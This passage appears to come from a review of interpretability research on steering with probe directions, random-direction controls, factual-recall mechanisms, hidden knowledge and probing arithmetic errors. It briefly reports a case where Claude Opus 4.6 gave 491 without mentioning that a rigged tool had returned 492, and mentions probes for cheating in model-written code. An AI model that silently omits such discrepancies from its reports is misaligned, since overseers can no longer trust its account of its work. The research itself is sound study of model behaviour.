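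Any sufficiently large edit will change some answers, so researchers compare the edit they are testing with random edits of the same size. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Interpretability without actionability*, using Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 medical concepts that users can adjust. The model had missed 85 emergencies in descriptions of patients. Suppressing the concepts most closely linked to the emergencies corrected 17 of these misses, but suppressing random concepts corrected 26.

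One random direction isn't enough as a control, because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high doses. Random effects can be much larger on yes-or-no questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that pushes perpendicular to the probe direction flipped up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if a strong push makes the answer random. The probe direction flipped more, and that difference is better evidence of a causal role than its flip rate alone.

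Doses need a common scale because hidden states differ enormously in size between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the variance per coordinate within a class averaged about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. This means a typical coordinate varies by about 0.1 in Llama and by 60 to 80 in Gemma, so adding a vector of length 1 noticeably changes Llama's hidden state but has a negligible effect on Gemma's. Expressing the dose as a fraction of the state's length helps, but they still needed doses ten times smaller for Gemma. They therefore compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each edit changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences.

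Testing several steering strengths gives more convincing evidence than testing one. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to acknowledge users who wanted recognition, rather than give them feedback. The model did so for 65% of 60 requests without steering, 82% when the added vector was half as long as the average hidden state, and 98% when it was equally long. At 1.5 times that length, the text became incoherent. The tests should also include a strength of zero, to check that the steering software doesn't change the output by itself. Kirin confirmed that adding a direction at zero strength reproduced the original output exactly.

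Incoherent text can also look like a change in behaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at steering strength 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5.

### Why a failed edit proves little

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong TriviaQA answers in seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They added the direction between right and wrong answers at one layer, just before the answer began, and tested six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. The researchers say the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the edit may have been badly set up.

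The second explanation deserves more weight than usual, because even random pushes tend to correct a few answers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, a random push corrected 6% to 9% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly at first but correctly in at least one of five further samples. If Roy and colleagues had also tested random directions, the results would have helped to show whether their edit was working at all.

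The choice of direction is a common reason that steering fails. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions ranging from the one that best separates two classes to the difference between their means. The best probe direction for truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, with the same side effect. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. A researcher who steers with a probe's weights has therefore probably chosen a weak direction. But trying more directions doesn't always help. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing one, including the mean difference and three trained methods, and found no consistent improvement in small tests.

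A general "correctness" direction may be unable to repair most errors, because a direction averaged over thousands of questions doesn't contain the specific answer to any one of them, such as "Hartford" or "Blaenavon". In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make this argument about programming errors, where one program needs a different boundary condition and another needs a missing line. They steered DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model, which writes code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text. Without steering, 43.3% of its programs passed their tests. The pass rate averaged 42.9% when they steered in ten random directions, and was 38.8% when they steered towards "correct" and 29.8% when they steered towards "wrong". The correctness direction therefore affected the output more than random ones did, but steering either way along it lowered the pass rate.

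Making a model withhold a wrong answer is easier than making it give the right one. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that the models rarely repeated when sampled again, but by only 2 to 5 points among those repeated in at least four of five samples. Where another sample had been right, steering corrected 3% to 11% of the wrong answers, about the same as random pushes. They interpret these corrections as cases where a small push tipped the model between nearly tied answers.

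An edit can also fail because it creates a state that the model never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. An edit that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41r$ from the centre. They also found that several common interventions move the states of real models away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers don't use the difference, but it can also activate computations that never run on ordinary text.

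Successful edits can mislead for the same reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them. On a pronoun task, these edited states were, if anything, closer to their nearest natural neighbours than those of other successful edits, so a simple distance check would not have caught them. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using such a pathway, but the share was about 30% for one optimised search method on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B.

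Editing a neighbouring token is a further check on whether an edit's effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far its edits moved the states of Gemma 3, by angle and by length, at two adjacent positions. The shifts were about equally unnatural at both, but they had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, which general disruption would not explain.

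### Readable early in training, but not steerable

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared decoding and steering throughout training. Xun tested six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four families of tasks included ignoring distracting cues and overriding a learned expectation. For each combination of model, checkpoint and task family, Xun trained a logistic regression probe for the target property and added the probe's direction to the hidden state at one site.

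Steering was measured by $e$, the average change in the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit. Xun compared this with random directions of the same length at the same site:

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects. A $z$ between −2 and 2 counted as no effect.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000, but steering had no effect beyond the random range in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the five exceptions were negative, meaning that steering towards the answer made it less likely, and all four occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive exception was the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, with a $z$ of 2.49, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. About two exceptions in 48 would occur by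 chance, though the cluster of early negative results is harder to explain that way.

The early probe scores may be weak evidence about the models' computation. At step 1,000, the models' own answer scores were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.65 at the four sizes for which Xun reports them. A model this early in training is unlikely to have worked out the answers, but its hidden states already encode the words of the prompt. If the prompts for the two classes differ in wording, a probe can separate the classes from that alone. Xun reports no probe on the initial token vectors, no classifier trained on the prompt text and no test of the untrained model at step 0, any of which would help to show whether the probes relied on wording. If they did, the steering failures are unsurprising and don't show that the models had the answers and failed to use them.

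The same doubt applies to Basu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B. A probe distinguished emergencies from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but steering corrected at most 19 of 79 missed emergencies. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to use. But the probe's AUROC was already 0.954 at layer 3. Of the 144 emergencies, 132 came from cases written by physicians, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. Classifying cases by source alone would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.83.

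The effects of Xun's interventions are also hard to compare across training because the added vector had a fixed length. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An added vector of length 1 was about 26 times the typical component at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. The negative effects early in training could be damage from adding too large a vector. Xun reports that the results were flat over a range of strengths, but doesn't list the strengths.

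Xun attributes the weak steering to the models representing the property more and more strongly while making relatively less use of it. The evidence is the effect of a unit push divided by the typical component. But this ratio falls as the component grows, even if the model responds to each unit of it as before. Multiplying the two estimates how much the natural component contributes to the answer. For the largest model at the end of training, that product is only about 0.005 logits, so the effect was tiny on either measure.

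The study is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a useful steering direction. It doesn't show that the property had no causal role, because Xun tested only one additive edit at one site, using the kind of direction that Sadeghi and Becker found weak. The paper's subtitle describes representations as readable "before they become causal", but no model showed a significant steering effect at the final checkpoint. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

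### Which parts of a probe direction affect the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a probe direction into smaller parts and tested each one separately. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly with "True" or "False". A truth direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

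To divide it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, here of 16,384. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, then

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how much small changes in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though that is more than the two or so expected by chance. The researchers then subtracted selected features from the hidden state and counted how often the answer flipped.

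| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features, chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe did poorly because alignment does not measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 contributes nothing to the probe's score if it is inactive, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 20 contributes 2. The paper's title is therefore broader than its result, which is that the probe direction affected the answers but the probe's weights alone did not identify the features responsible.

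Every output was still "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from incoherent text. The size of the edit doesn't explain them either. Removing the features most aligned with the probe flipped fewer answers than removing those high in both rankings, even though the former made up 13.9% of the state's length and the latter 5.7%. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, these shares were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Removing random features barely changed the next-token probabilities, but this control is weaker because it matched the number of features and not the size of the edit.

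In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These features pushed the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement was true. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model that had been told to lie, and such a model may differ from one that gives a wrong answer without being told to.

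Tiwari and colleagues found that the method can fail before any edit if the autoencoder doesn't capture the signal the probe uses. For a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original state.

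## Factual errors: missing knowledge, false association or an unspoken right answer

Suppose a model keeps answering that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven. There are three possible explanations, and each predicts a different observation. The model may never have learned the capital. It may have learned a strong link between Connecticut and New Haven because texts about the state often mention the city. Or its hidden states may contain information favouring Hartford that a probe can detect but that doesn't determine the output.

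| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | "Hartford" does no better than other cities on any test, even when the researcher supplies it as a candidate |
| False association | Blocking information about "Connecticut" from the position that produces the answer makes "New Haven" much less likely |
| Unspoken right answer | A probe ranks "Hartford" above the wrong candidates, although the model rarely or never gives it |

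These explanations can overlap. A model with a false link to New Haven may or may not have learned about Hartford, so evidence for one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied what happens when recall succeeds. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. The models completed all of these prompts correctly, for example continuing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The account has three stages:

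1. Early feed-forward blocks add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token ("Music").
2. Attention brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token read the enriched subject and extract the attribute that the relation calls for.

Later papers often describe the third stage as two steps, in which attention carries the subject's information to the last token and the upper layers then extract the answer. Geva and colleagues describe the attention heads as doing both at once.

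Evidence for the first stage comes from the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer to find the most likely next tokens at that point. For the hidden state at the last token of "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues took the 50 tokens ranked highest for each subject and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the output of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

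Attention knockout traces the flow of information to the last token by setting attention scores to minus infinity, so that their weights become zero. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words reduced the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

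The evidence for extraction is less complete. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output of at least one layer favoured the final answer over every other token. Feed-forward blocks did so for only 31.3%. When attention extracted the answer, it had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the attention heads were selecting an attribute and not just copying the most prominent one.

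Knockout can miss information that moved between positions in earlier layers, and the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers. Other model families may store facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Geva and colleagues left wrong answers out of their analysis, so their account doesn't show which stage fails when a model makes a mistake.

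### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, applied this account to errors. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the one after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

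$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \tfrac12(P_i + Q_i)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when they don't overlap. For example, if blocking changes the probabilities of two names from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.19. If they change only to 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.007.

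Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. Associated errors made up about 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

Their example of a false association is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. The same link could lead a model to complete one sentence about him correctly but also to write "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" (he was born in Honolulu). Their example of a correct sentence, that he studied in Chicago, is also wrong. Obama taught law there but went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The example is not from their data, which contains no questions about cities.

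The models' hidden states for associated errors were much like those for correct answers. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token states for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. This fits the three-stage account, because a hidden state that receives little information about the person mostly reflects wording that many prompts share.

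Cheang and colleagues then tested several ways of distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers. They trained the detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested them on 200 of each, using five random splits. The consistency test, which compares five sampled answers, used a separate set of 200 examples per category. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
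|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The last-token probe on Mistral scored 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Unassociated errors mostly concern obscure people, so a detector can score well on them just by recognising obscurity. On LLaMA, the number of Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87 for unassociated errors, only 0.06 below the best probe.

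Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. But it refused questions that led to associated errors about as often as questions it had originally answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them.

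### How much the labelling decides

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking attention to the subject, then reported that associated errors depend on attention to the subject. They acknowledge that this result is expected given how they sorted the errors, but point out that two other interventions, corrupting the subject's hidden states and corrupting the last token's, also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

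These checks are less independent than they seem. The subject's hidden states can affect the answer only if later positions attend to them, so corrupting those states tests almost the same path as blocking attention. The blocked information would have arrived at the last token's state.

The threshold can also affect the detection scores. Suppose half the correct answers have a divergence above the average and the rest are distributed like the unassociated errors. A detector that measured only divergence would rank the upper half of correct answers above every unassociated error and the lower half at chance, for an AUROC of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Similarly, it could reach 0.75 for associated errors by learning the opposite rule, that wrong answers depend on the subject more than usual. Some of the probe's 0.69 for associated errors may therefore result from how the researchers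 selected them. Comparing each group of errors with correct answers of similar divergence would remove this problem.

Measurements that don't involve attention provide better support. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the people with the most views, the shares were 34% and 14%. Sampled answers were also more consistent for associated errors, so consistency detects them poorly. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorts questions by how often the names in the question and answer occur together, without measuring attention. As co-occurrence increased, models became more confident and more consistent even when they were wrong, and most detectors performed barely better than chance in the group with the highest co-occurrence. The conclusion that false associations are hard to detect therefore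 doesn't depend on Cheang and colleagues' labels, although their exact scores do.

A large effect from blocking attention also doesn't prove that the model learned a false fact about the person. Blocking removes the name as well as anything the model has stored about the person. A model asked for the father of someone with a Swedish name may guess a Swedish first name, and that guess would depend strongly on the name even if the model had never encountered that person.

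### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model that lacks a fact can output "I don't know" or a fluent, confident and wrong answer. Researchers often call the second confabulation. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for hidden-state features that help determine which of these happens in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at the name's last token into features, and scored each feature by

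$$s_{\text{known}} = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of names in each group for which the feature is active. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. To find general features, they chose those whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest. The resulting known-name feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

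Both features came from the base model, but they also affected the version trained for chat. Steering the 2-billion-parameter chat model with the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every question, while steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so it may have disrupted the model generally, although the researchers also tested random features at the same strength. Editing the weights gave more convincing evidence because it adds nothing to the hidden state. Refusals fell sharply when the edit prevented every part of the model from writing along the unknown-name direction.

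The features also affected recall. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in later heads, including those that normally extract its attributes, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. Recognising a name may therefore influence both whether a model answers and how much stored information reaches the last token. The steering effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

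Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model made by Anthropic, give more direct evidence that recognizing a name suppresses refusal. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names inhibit them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, but answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When researchers strengthened the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

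The same mechanism can produce an ordinary error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Some known-name features were active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse. But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. So these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

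The Karpathy example also shows why missing knowledge can look like a false association. The model's guess depended on recognising him as a deep-learning researcher, so blocking attention to his name would probably have changed the answer, but that would not mean the model had learned that he wrote the paper. Similarly, almost any model will recognise "Connecticut", and this recognition could make it less likely to say "I don't know" even if it never learned the capital.

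A feature that indicates uncertainty about the answer, not just whether the name is familiar, might help. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. Its activation just before the answer distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

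### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe could find a right answer that the model usually fails to give. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one their error-detection probe rated most likely to be correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this improved accuracy on all three tasks: TriviaQA, Winobias and arithmetic. On TriviaQA, the gain was small for questions the model usually answered correctly, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some patterns of error, including usually giving the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one.

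Those large gains partly reflect how the researchers defined the groups. When most of the samples give the same wrong answer, choosing the most common answer always fails, so a probe that picks the right answer only some of the time will look much better. The result still shows that a probe can use the hidden states to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a way to correct errors.

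Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed the idea into a definition of hidden knowledge. They start with a method that scores possible answers to a question, and measure how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{number of right–wrong pairs}}$$

$K$ is close to an AUROC calculated within one question. If $K = 1$, every right answer outranks every wrong one, a case called perfect knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on its hidden states gives a significantly higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

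One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows three scores from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer. The second is the probability that it calls a proposed answer correct when shown one. The third comes from a linear probe on its hidden states.

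| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the probe scores the right answer higher in all eight. Yet it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half. A model can therefore have perfect knowledge by this definition while the probe rates every answer as more likely wrong than right. The example may also combine a false association with an unspoken right answer. The model seems to link "B58" with BMW, but the probe, using the model's hidden states,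 scores Volvo higher once the candidates are supplied.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was not among them. The probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

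For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. The figure fell to 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples had little practical benefit. It raised the models' average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. When the researchers added the reference answer to sample sets that lacked it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Much of the measured hidden knowledge therefore concerns answers that the models hardly ever produce.

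### Whether ranking an answer amounts to knowing it

Ranking supplied answers is a form of recognition, like choosing from a list in an exam. Recall is harder because the model has to produce the answer from the question alone. Gekhman and colleagues provide good evidence that models can recognize the right answer, but this doesn't show that the answer was available when the model made its mistake.

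One reason is that the probe reads the hidden state at the end of "Volvo Buses", and the run that produced "BMW" never computed that state. The candidate also gives the model new information, since the word "Buses" suggests what kind of vehicle the B58 is. A model might similarly connect an author's name to a book when it sees both, even if it doesn't produce the name from the title alone. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that whether a model can recall an encoded fact depends on the direction of the question and how popular the fact is.

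The probe might also rely on something other than the fact. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on questions that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to compare answers and not just detect hard questions. Each right answer came from greedy decoding, while the wrong one came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes unusual tokens more likely. The probe could have learned that strange-looking answers tend to be wrong. When the model never gave the right answer, the right candidate came from the dataset and all the wrong ones from the model, so a preference for real names over invented ones could also help the probe. Adding reference answers from other questions as wrong candidates would test this.

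Chance is a less plausible explanation because the models produced an average of more than 200 different answers to each question about spouses, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. The probe also outperformed the output probabilities, so it doesn't simply choose the answer the model is most likely to generate. But the researchers used only one wording of each question, although their definition averages over paraphrases, and they didn't check whether the models knew related facts.

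A stricter test would make the model produce at least part of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the answer's first token and has the model complete it. To check that the cue alone doesn't explain a correct answer, it compares the right first token with the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. For the capital of Connecticut, a researcher could supply the start of "Hartford" and compare the result with those from supplying the starts of other cities' names.

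Training can also reveal facts that a model rarely expresses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model's own occasional right answers, which made it recall those facts reliably. The training introduced no new facts, so the original errors were not evidence that the knowledge was missing. However, the method needs the model to give the right answer at least occasionally, so it can't settle the cases where none of Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples was right.

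The most likely explanation depends on the model's size. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates facts that a model hasn't encoded from facts that it has encoded but can't recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Much larger models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When a very small model gives a wrong answer, missing knowledge is therefore the most likely explanation unless specific evidence shows that the model has encoded the fact.

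## Errors in calculation and inference: finding where the right value is lost

A model can have all the facts a question needs and still answer wrongly, because it may have to work out one value before finding another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", it has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The prompt contains neither name, and a model that answers directly never writes "Lennon". When the answer is wrong, researchers can search the hidden states for both names to see which step failed.

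### How the search works

The researcher first lists the intermediate values that a correct solution needs. For each value, they work out the earliest token at which the hidden states could contain it, then look for it in every layer at that token and later ones. For example, Lennon's name could appear from the song title onwards, because the model has read "the performer of" by then. The error probably began at the first value that is missing or wrong.

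| What the researcher finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No trace of Lennon | The first step failed |
| Another singer in Lennon's place | The first step gave a wrong result, and the second may have worked normally on it |
| Lennon, but a wrong final answer | The second step failed, or the model didn't use the result of the first |

Only a causal test can show whether the model used a value. The researcher also has to run the same search on questions the model answers correctly. If a tool often fails to find Lennon there, its failure to find him in a wrong run is only weak evidence that the model lost him. The list may also not match what the model does, since a model could have learned a direct link between *Imagine* and Yoko Ono that skips Lennon.

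### Four tools for reading values

A value probe is a classifier that picks a value from a fixed set, such as the ten digits. Its main weakness is that it may calculate the value itself. If a hidden state held the numbers 327 and 471 in two separate coordinates, a linear probe with a weight of 1 on each would output 798, even if the model had never added them.

The logit lens uses the model's own output layer without further training, so it can't learn to do the addition itself. But it reveals a value only if the hidden state already encodes it in a form the output layer can decode, and it shows only single tokens. Gemma 2, for example, splits numbers into digits, so if the answer is 798, the lens could show at most the 7 at the equals sign.

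Patchscopes makes the model describe a hidden state in words. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used it on two-step questions. They saved the hidden state at the end of the song title, then ran a second prompt with three short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by an "x". They replaced the hidden state at the "x" with the saved one and let the model continue. If it wrote "John Lennon is an English musician", they counted Lennon as present in the saved state.

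This test can find names in early layers that the logit lens misses, but the remaining layers may look up the name during the test. For example, a state that represents only the song could lead the model to write "*Imagine* is a song by John Lennon". The test was also lenient, because Biran and colleagues tried every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations for each, or about 96 attempts per saved state in a 32-layer model.

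Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are trained to describe hidden states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a token's initial vector and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training reduces the average squared error

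$$\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the rebuilt state. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states.

In one example, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that value. A separate method that traces how features influence the output supported this. It found that a feature for "ends with 91" was active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's result did.

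This would be weak evidence without the second method, because the descriptions often contain false details. For example, when the input was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims repeated at several tokens were more often true. A number is a specific detail, so finding 491 at several tokens would be stronger evidence than finding it at one.

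The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could in principle add two numbers that it reads from the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it is less able to draw such inferences than a model that sees the whole text. They trained most of their autoencoders on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so following a value from layer to layer would require training several more.

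### Three-digit addition

Addition is a convenient test because the right value is always known. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 (1.04%) wrong, and all but one of these wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. The model writes this digit first, so it has to account for carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

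Sun and colleagues therefore probed for the hundreds digit in the hidden state at the equals sign. They used 800 sums, about half of them with wrong answers, and kept 30% for testing. At each of the 26 layers they trained four kinds of probe:

| Probe | How it gets a digit from the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | One weight vector gives a number, which is rounded |
| Circular | Two weight vectors give a point in a plane, and its angle gives the digit |
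| Logistic regression | Each digit has its own weight vector, and the highest score wins |
| Small neural network | A layer of 512 units gives ten scores, and the highest wins |

For the circular probe, the formula is

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\; w_2^\top h), \qquad \text{digit} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

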